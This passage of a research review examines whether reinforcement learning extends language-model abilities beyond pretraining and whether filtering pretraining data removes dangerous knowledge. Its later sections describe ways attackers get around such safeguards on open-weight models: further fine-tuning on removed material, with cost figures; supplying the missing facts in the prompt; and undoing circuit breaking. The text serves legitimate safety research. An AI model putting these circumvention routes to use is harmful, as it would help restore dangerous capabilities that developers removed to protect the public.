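where z is the record of everything an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, π is a way of acting, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The supremum, sup, picks out the way of acting that reveals the largest difference.

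An agent may learn nothing from a difference it can detect. Repainting every button on a website, for example, would make d greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues' argument is a position, not an experimental result, and the evidence for it is mixed. AdA, which trained under many rule sets, learned to work out new ones, but training on LegoEnv's many environments brought no statistically significant gain outside them.

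Language-model agents start with what they learned from human text, so none of the work on them is evidence about closed worlds. Huang and colleagues say these agents inherit strong reasoning, and the ability to break tasks into parts, from their base models. When such an agent succeeds in a new environment, it may be using what it learned from text rather than from practice in that environment.

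### Language models that set their own tasks

The same caution applies to language models trained without human-written tasks. In R-Zero, one of the systems Huang and colleagues describe, a challenger sets problems near the limit of what a solver can do, and the solver trains on them. The problems get harder as the solver improves, much as an opponent in self-play gets stronger. Most such methods still need either tasks whose answers a program can check or people to check the quality of the tasks.

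In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used one model in both roles. It wrote short programs and then had to work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself from examples. Running the code checked the answers. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the model's reward for proposing the task was

1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1.

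A task solved in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while a task that is never solved earns nothing. This reward pushes the model towards tasks that are hard but still possible. The training improved the model's results on programming and mathematics tests. "Zero" means that the training used no human-written tasks, but the researchers started with Qwen models, which had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

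For SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen base model by having it play simple games against itself, including noughts and crosses and a very small version of poker. Its scores on mathematics tests went up, although the training included no mathematics problems. Poker rewards working through cases and weighing probabilities, which are also useful in mathematics. But an agent trained from scratch only on poker could not read the test questions. The base model could read them and had already seen plenty of mathematics, so the games may have taught it new ways to reason or just made it use what it knew more consistently.

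Pretraining a model only on artificial data would separate these explanations better. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), researchers took a step in this direction by training language models on the output of cellular automata, the simple worlds of on and off cells described earlier. They then trained the models further on reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Models that had started with complex automata did better on these later tasks than models that had started with uniform or repetitive ones, and often better than those that had started with highly chaotic ones. Training on complex automata made chess easier to learn, but the models still had to be trained on chess games.

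## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what pretraining supplied

The doubt about what SPIRAL's model gained from its games applies to reasoning models in general, because developers usually apply RL to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, its capabilities are limited by the pretraining text rather than the RL environment. If RL adds abilities, even a developer who knows the text well and has tested the base model could find that the trained model can do things they didn't expect.

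### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

Group-based RL learns only from groups in which some attempts earn more than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 99% when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.8% when the model succeeds, or fails, only once in a thousand attempts. The model therefore learns as little from a problem it nearly always solves as from one it nearly always fails.

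Whether a model ever solves a very hard problem during training depends heavily on the total number of attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 10 million, the chance of no success is only about 1 in 22,000. Only the number of attempts differs between the two cases, so whether a model has effective support for a problem depends partly on how much computing the developer is willing to pay for.

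### Small probabilities and true zeros

Many RL methods also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a complete answer, r(y) its reward, π the model in training and π₀ the base model. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any one problem, the best possible result is

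π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A model that started with a success rate of one in a thousand would then end at about 96%, and one that started at one in a million would end at about 2%. A model that started at exactly zero would stay at zero.

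Removing the penalty doesn't get around this, since the model still learns only from answers it produces. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states the general rule that standard RL can't teach a model to produce an output that had zero probability at the start.

However, language models don't normally assign a probability of exactly zero to any answer, because the last step of the network turns each token's score into a probability using an exponential function, which is always positive. The probability can still be extremely small. If a model gives each correct token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99, it writes the whole solution about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.98 per token, it does so about once in 590 million. The theoretical rule about zeros therefore excludes almost no solutions, but some are too rare for training to find in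 practice.

RL might overcome that obstacle because one network handles every problem, so practice on easy problems can change how the model approaches hard ones. In the same example, if practice raised the probability of each token in the long solution from 0.98 to 0.99, the solution would become about 25,000 times more common, even though training had never rewarded it. The formula for the ideal result leaves out this effect because it treats each problem separately. Only experiments can settle how far improvement carries over from one problem to another.

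### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RL adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, with answers checked automatically. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

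With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than the base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. In a separate training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

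A model that makes hundreds of attempts could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model and the RL-trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the RL-trained model had at least one for 23. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

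They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions, and found it was about as high as for the base model's own typical answers. They concluded that RL had made the model use existing lines of reasoning more often, an effect researchers often call "sharpening". The probability check covered only two competition problems, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of scores.

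*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same idea. It used 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards when it always chose its most probable next token. Given 64 varied attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. RL had made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

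Sharpening alone doesn't explain why RL-trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts. In the ideal result above, a correct grader raises the chance of success on every problem the model can already solve, so more attempts should never favour the base model. The loss must come from how training works in practice. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, one cause is that training uses only a limited sample of answers and can narrow the range of answers the model produces. For instance, if a model has a common method and a rare one, training may reinforce the common method many times before the rare one appears. Problems that only the rare method solves then become harder for the model to solve.

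Yue and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap between the trained model and the base model. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 attempts helped slightly, and so did making the trained model's answers more varied, but the base model still solved more problems when both were given many attempts. Adding a penalty for diverging from the base model made performance with 128 attempts considerably worse.

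Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect from RL. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, whether they were given few attempts or many. A network of that size could therefore hold the extra ability, but RL had not produced it. Yue and colleagues write that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result for RL.

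### Problems the base model had missed

If base models can already solve a test's problems within a thousand attempts, the test can show little about whether RL adds new abilities. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. It started from 53,682 mathematics problems and kept a small set that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times and a much stronger model could solve. A range of models with up to 8 billion parameters then each made 1,024 attempts at every remaining problem. Each of the 181 problems in the resulting test was never solved by at least one of these models. The problems cover ordinary high-school topics, and their median estimated difficulty for people is 4 out of 10.

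They then counted how many of a base model's unsolved problems its trained version could solve, again with 1,024 attempts. Three RL-trained models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 6, 9 and 11 of its 115 unsolved problems. Another RL-trained model, whose training emphasized exploration more, solved 21 of 99. Two distilled models did far better, solving 59% and 66% of the problems their own base models had missed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the distilled and RL-trained models differ in other ways too.

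Even the small gains from RL may be partly luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,024. The base model might therefore solve some of the problems on the unsolved list in a second round, without any training. The researchers recommend measuring the base model again before testing a new training method, which would show how many it solves.

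*KARL* (2026), a paper from the data and AI company Databricks, argues that RL does more for agents that search through documents. Its agent runs a series of searches and then writes an answer. After three rounds of RL on questions about biomedical research, the agent's best score from two attempts exceeded the base model's best score from 16. For questions about facts scattered across web pages, the researchers removed from the training data those that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After a round of RL on other such questions, the agent could answer 37.2% of the removed questions at least some of the time.

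Sixteen failed attempts are too few to establish that the base model couldn't answer a question. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Without any training, it then has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16 attempts. If most of the "unsolved" questions were like this, luck would account for the whole effect. The improvement on biomedical questions is harder to dismiss, because the trained agent did better at every number of attempts tested. However, in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed well over 16 attempts to catch up.

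### Starting RL earlier

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that whether RL goes beyond what pretraining supplied depends on what happens just before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied RL directly to some copies and put others through supervised fine-tuning first, a common step in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions.

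After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised a model's single-attempt success on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and substantially improved its success with 32 attempts. On copies of the model that had first learned from written solutions, RL raised single-attempt success but slightly lowered success with 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues think these copies had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined what they knew.

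This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the base models catch up. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, or because their model had been trained on much less mathematics and so had more left to learn. Some of their runs also failed to improve early in training, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the figures above come from runs that improved.

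On harder, competition-style problems, direct RL was less effective. Making the model four times as large improved its performance before RL but didn't increase the gain from RL. Pretraining on another 10 billion tokens, rich in mathematics and reasoning, made that gain much larger. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during RL didn't change the final result. Extra attempts help only if they find successes that training would otherwise have missed, whereas better pretraining makes successes more common across all problems.

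Longer RL has mixed results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ProRL, a project that trained models for much longer than usual. The models kept solving new problems on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. In the *MATH-Beyond* test, the earlier version of ProRL solved 9 of the 115 unsolved problems, and the later version, which had more training, solved 11.

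### Just beyond what the model knows

In all these studies except Bansal and colleagues', the researchers used models whose pretraining data they had not chosen. If such a model solves a new problem after RL, nobody can be sure that it hadn't seen something very similar during pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves.

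They pretrained small models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a network of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations in a problem determined its difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

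In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, the pretrained model could solve nearly all of these problems and some with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran RL separately on each of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised success on a single attempt but made no difference with 128 attempts, whichever range of problems it had trained on. Yue and colleagues saw the same sharpening. On harder problems, the result depended on what the model had practised. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations let the model solve more problems within 128 attempts, both in that range and in the range of 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. According to Zhang and colleagues, such gains vanish if the practice problems are much too hard or were already covered in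 pretraining.

Practising on problems of intermediate difficulty therefore taught the model to solve problems that it could almost never solve before. The base model would have scored close to zero on a test of problems with 15 to 20 operations, with little indication that RL could improve the score.

A second experiment tested whether skill carries over to a new setting. Most of the pretraining problems used one kind of story (context A) and had 2 to 20 operations. A small share used a different kind (context B) and had only two operations. RL then used equal amounts of both contexts, at every level of difficulty.

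RL did not transfer the model's skill to context B when that context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve context B problems with up to 20 operations, although it had seen only the simplest ones in pretraining. The largest improvement with 128 attempts was 60 percentage points. The model's correct solutions to the harder problems also tended to be structured less like those in context A, so it was doing more than rewording old solutions.

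The 1% figure is not a general threshold. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens and 0.1% is 10 million. Modern models are trained on far more text, so a topic could make up a tiny share of it and still amount to many examples. The researchers also did not find the exact point between 0.1% and 1% at which transfer begins. Their experiment does show that simple examples in pretraining can be enough for RL to build on, even without hard ones.

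Zhang and colleagues also tried basing part of the reward on correct intermediate steps, and single-attempt success on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Checking the steps stopped the model from earning rewards for right answers that it had reached by faulty reasoning.

### Knowing the parts but not the whole

An even simpler experiment separates knowing the components of a solution from being able to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls the components "primitives" and argues that the effect of RL depends on whether a model can carry out each primitive when told which one to use, and on effective support. Researchers can measure both beforehand.

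If a model has the primitives for a task and already produces some full solutions, RL can make those solutions more common. If it has the primitives but rarely or never combines them, the difficulty is in learning to combine them. If it lacks a primitive, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 8 becomes 1. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a model earned a reward only if every step was correct.

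Qu made several versions of three small language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Qu trained some versions only on F and others on F and G separately, then trained some from each group on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. All versions then went through the same RL. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each version could solve in 64 attempts, before and after RL. The figures after RL are averages over three runs.

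| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, and 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, and 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, and 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, and 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

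The fourth row is the most informative. All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems before RL, and two still solved none afterwards. Those two had every skill they needed and would have earned a reward for combining them, but they never produced a complete solution during training that RL could reinforce.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it went from zero to 50%. But Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before RL began. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts in the pre-RL test would fail 64% of the time. Gemma's score of zero was therefore misleading, because it already had a very small amount of effective support, which RL turned into a reliable skill.

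The models that had practised F and seen 300 combinations almost always failed when Qu asked them to perform G alone, but they used G correctly within some complete solutions. Someone who tested only the separate skills would have concluded that these models didn't know G. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether testing the separate skills improves predictions once effective support is known.

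Gemma's result suggests that RL can sometimes teach a model a combination it has never seen. Qu also cites an earlier experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions, withheld the combinations, and found that RL could teach those too. The two failures Qu reports show that RL doesn't always do this. But they involved an artificial task with only two operations, and a real mathematical or programming problem usually has several possible solutions, any of which training might find.

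### Searching in several steps

Agents that use tools can improve by using the result of one search to make the next, which a model answering from memory can't do. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore use a measure called PASS@(k,T), which varies both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of tool use in each attempt, T.

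They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search a small set of paragraphs. Of the 200 training questions, half needed two independent searches, and half needed a second search based on the result of the first. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. They then tested each version on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 mathematics problems, for which it had no search tool. Each version got 64 attempts per problem, with up to five rounds of searching where the tool was available.

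| Type of problem | Solved by base model | Solved after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only by base model | Solved after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Sequential searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the last row that RL expanded what the agent could do. On sequential searches, the base model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL-trained model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

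However, the two models differed on only six of the sequential questions. If either model were equally likely to do better on each, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. In mathematics, three problems were gained and three lost. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of a real difference, but combining groups after seeing the results makes it easier to find an apparent effect.

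The difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning is clearer. After RL, the agent solved nine sequential questions that it didn't solve after supervised fine-tuning, and the reverse was true of only one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned agent averaged about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after RL. Copying expert solutions apparently replaced many of the agent's own approaches, including some that worked.

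Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a change in how often the agent uses strategies that the base model already had. Neither the base model nor the RL-trained agent benefited much from more than two rounds of searching. The RL-trained agent did better mainly because it made better use of what it found. This explanation is compatible with the agent solving new problems, because training could make a strategy that the base model used very rarely common enough to succeed within 64 attempts.

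RL didn't change the number of mathematics problems solved, but training hadn't included any mathematics, so the result doesn't indicate what RL on mathematics would do. It does show that practice at searching didn't carry over to a quite different task, whereas SPIRAL's practice at games apparently did. Because the tasks and training methods were so different, neither result establishes how much transfer to expect in general.

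### Reach, with a limit that can move

These studies support the reach version of the claim. In Qu's experiment, two models had learned F and G and would have been rewarded for combining them, so neither missing facts nor missing rewards can explain why RL didn't help. The models had no first success for RL to reinforce. After 100 worked examples, they sometimes produced complete solutions, and RL then made those solutions much more common.

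The stronger claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base model fits the evidence less well. If "beyond" means producing an output that had zero probability, the claim is true but rules out almost nothing, since real models give every output some probability. If it means solving problems that the base model can't solve in any realistic number of attempts, Gemma and the models that went from problems with 10 operations to problems with 15 to 20 are partial counterexamples. In both counterexamples, training could build on either a few rare successes or problems only slightly harder than those the model already knew.

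Yue and colleagues' results also fit this account. They tested models on kinds of mathematics and programming that pretraining had covered extensively, so the base model could already produce many of the solutions. RL could improve performance more by making those solutions reliable than by finding new ones. It's less clear why the RL-trained models lost some abilities, or whether better training methods would prevent this.

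Most of the models in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the two most carefully controlled experiments used artificial problems. A leading AI company can run many more attempts, so RL can find rarer successes. The company can also supply problems of intermediate difficulty, reward partial progress, or add a few examples written by people or by a stronger model. Each of these steps changes what RL can find, even if the final task and its reward stay the same.

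## Whether leaving dangerous material out leaves the ability out

RL builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so a developer might try to prevent an ability by keeping the relevant material out of the pretraining text. This is called data filtering. Researchers can use it to test the content version of the claim directly, by training two models of the same design on the same amount of text, one with the material on some subject and one without it, and comparing what they can do.

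If Cannell is right that training data completely constrains capability in practice, the filtered model should lack the ability. The content version alone doesn't imply this, since a model could keep the ability if the filter missed some documents or if it worked out the missing facts from other documents.

### Training a model to be ignorant

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used related but fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy, which experts had already turned into a public test.

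Their filter first searched every training document for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to identify documents that were really about the subject. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

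The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword search flagged. That was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A weaker version kept the classifier for the final stage and removed about 5% of the documents there. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little. The filtered and unfiltered models all trained on 550 billion tokens.

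The public test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model reached about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so a model can do nearly as well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

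On the version without visible options, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The ranking was the same when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, a simple form of elicitation. Filtering caused no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of subjects outside biology.

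This is good evidence that a filter can remove factual knowledge without damaging the rest of a model. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached 50% on the public test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. The experiment doesn't show what the same filter would do to a model that had learned the subject well.

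### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse requests about a dangerous subject it has already learned. The knowledge stays in the network, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to recover it. An attacker who downloads a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject instead.

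To test how easily the removed knowledge could be restored, the researchers trained their filtered models on documents about the subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models' scores improved but remained well below the unfiltered model's. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores.

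The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good documents would be harder to get than computing power, since the proxy dataset and its tests cost over $200,000. Filtering therefore makes the subject expensive to relearn. The content version predicts only this, because under it the limit disappears once the missing facts are added to a model's environment.

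An attacker may be able to get around filtering without training the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract, which contained the answer, with each question. The filtered models performed well. Filtering had removed facts about the subject, but not the ability to read a passage about it and use the information in it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

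The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the documents with deliberate errors and mixed the results into the training text. This didn't suppress knowledge of the subject any better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit hints in the test questions, so a higher score on such a test may not mean the model has learned any correct facts.

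### Why one of the researchers changed his mind

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of supplying information in the prompt, arguing that an attacker with a search tool could find it without a language model, so the model would add little. In a later post, O'Brien (2026) calls this a mistake that came from thinking about the chatbots of the time. By late 2026 he was using a group of AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he can program well himself.

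An agent that can look up a fact missing from its training data can also carry out the next steps of a task. Gaps in its pretraining then matter less than what it can find while it works. Filtering the training data doesn't limit the sources the agent consults afterwards, so a forecast based only on that data would underestimate what the agent can do.

O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and worries that his paper gave a "too rosy" picture of it. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then to fail as models improve. He thinks a robust defence would have to stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it when someone supplies the facts, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He hasn't withdrawn any of the experimental results, but he thinks the paper should have emphasised how an attacker could get around filtering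 rather than what filtering could do.

### What a filter misses

Researchers at Anthropic got a smaller effect from a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived was

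(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

The filter removed a third of that advantage, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge, prose or code. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model had little knowledge that filtering could remove. The researchers did not test how easily further training would restore what the filter had removed.

They also compared several methods of recognising harmful text. A large model with detailed instructions was the most accurate on documents that a language model had written for the comparison. But when the team used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. This failure doesn't count against the content version, since the facts may have stayed in the training data.

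Some of the facts a filter misses are in documents about other subjects. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that deletes whole documents must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of useful text around them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and wanted the models to retain their knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could still read those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, they also replaced each marked token with a placeholder.

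Models trained this way did better in biology than models trained with whole documents removed, when both did equally badly in medicine. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its written answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. It did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered model, and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

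### How the effect changes with size

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. They measured this as a slowdown in computing power. Suppose that an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the computing power used in training, and a filtered model's loss falls more slowly, in proportion to C^(−b). If the two start from the same level, an unfiltered model needs only C′ to match the filtered one, where C′^a = C^b. The slowdown is then

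C / C′ = C^(1 − b/a),

which grows with C whenever b is smaller than a. If b were half of a, a hundred times as much computing power would make the slowdown ten times as large.

Among the largest models, one trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

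As long as b is above zero, larger filtered models still know more medicine than smaller ones, though they improve more slowly with size than unfiltered models do. That may satisfy a developer who wants to stay behind the best available model. But a large enough filtered model could still exceed a fixed level of danger that a developer wants to stay below.

The trend could also reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. They call this possible pattern "U-shaped" scaling, and their own models are far too small to rule it out. Their best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random errors to its labels made filtering much less effective. If a filter misses 5% of the text on a subject and the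 training data contains a billion tokens on it, 50 million get through. With ten times as much data, 500 million get through. Larger models usually train on more text and learn more from each example, and both make filtering less effective.

Size also affects how easily someone can restore the knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, to catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training on medical text as a model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge afterwards. Filtering kept its advantage over erasure in larger models, but larger models of every kind needed less of this training relative to the computing power used in pretraining.

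### Facts that no document states

Even if a filter removed every explicit statement of a fact, a model might still infer it from the remaining evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, showed this kind of inference in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a city's name with a code and trained a model only on the distances between the coded city and other, named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example named Paris as the coded city. Other models trained on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and models trained on an unknown function's inputs and outputs could produce its definition.

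The models gave these answers without first reasoning in writing. In some cases, training on the examples worked when putting them in a prompt did not, so a model can draw conclusions during training that it wouldn't draw from reading the same evidence later. Keeping an explicit statement of a fact out of the training text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't state it.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a related kind of inference on a newer model, GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on descriptions of invented chatbots, including their names and habits, but not on any conversations with them. When GPT-4o was shown replies typical of one of these chatbots, it could work out which one had written them. To do this, it had to combine a description from its training with new evidence in the prompt, much as an agent might combine general science with a result it has just observed.

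These inferences are consistent with the content version. Three accurate distances are usually enough to fix a point on a map, so the distances already implied the answer. But such inferences are a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the content version by filtering training data, because a filter selects text about a particular subject, and the evidence may be in text that seems to be about something else.

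A commenter on an earlier post by O'Brien objected that a capable model could reconstruct the knowledge removed in *Deep Ignorance* from "shadows" of it that might remain in general text, such as basic science, descriptions of experiments, news reports and fiction. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the basic science too or weaken the model's general reasoning. The commenter asked whether the researchers had tried approaching the subject indirectly, by describing the desired result without naming it. The proxy test consisted of direct questions about facts, so it could miss an ability to reconstruct those facts step by step.

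It is hard to know how much this matters for filtering in practice. The examples in *Connecting the Dots* were much cleaner than the traces a filter leaves behind, since every distance was to the same city and training repeated the pattern many times. The method was also unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn something complicated. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* apparently reconstructed very little, or they would have scored higher. But GPT-4 made these inferences better than GPT-3.5, and *Connecting the Dots* left a careful study of model size to future work. If the ability keeps improving, a filter that works on today's small experimental models could fail on a larger model trained on the same text.

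### Abilities that rest on facts and abilities that rest on reasoning

Some abilities depend on facts that nobody could work out by reasoning alone, such as the safe dose of a new drug, which people learn from trials. Other abilities consist mostly of general reasoning. If a developer deleted every page that mentions the quadratic formula from the training data, a model good at algebra could still derive it in a few lines.

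Filtering should work better on the first kind. Text that reports a particular experimental result is usually rare and full of distinctive terms, so a classifier has a good chance of finding it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their filter worked because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas tendencies such as writing abusive text don't need precise knowledge. Two other teams found that filtering harmful text sometimes made it easier to elicit such behaviour from models.

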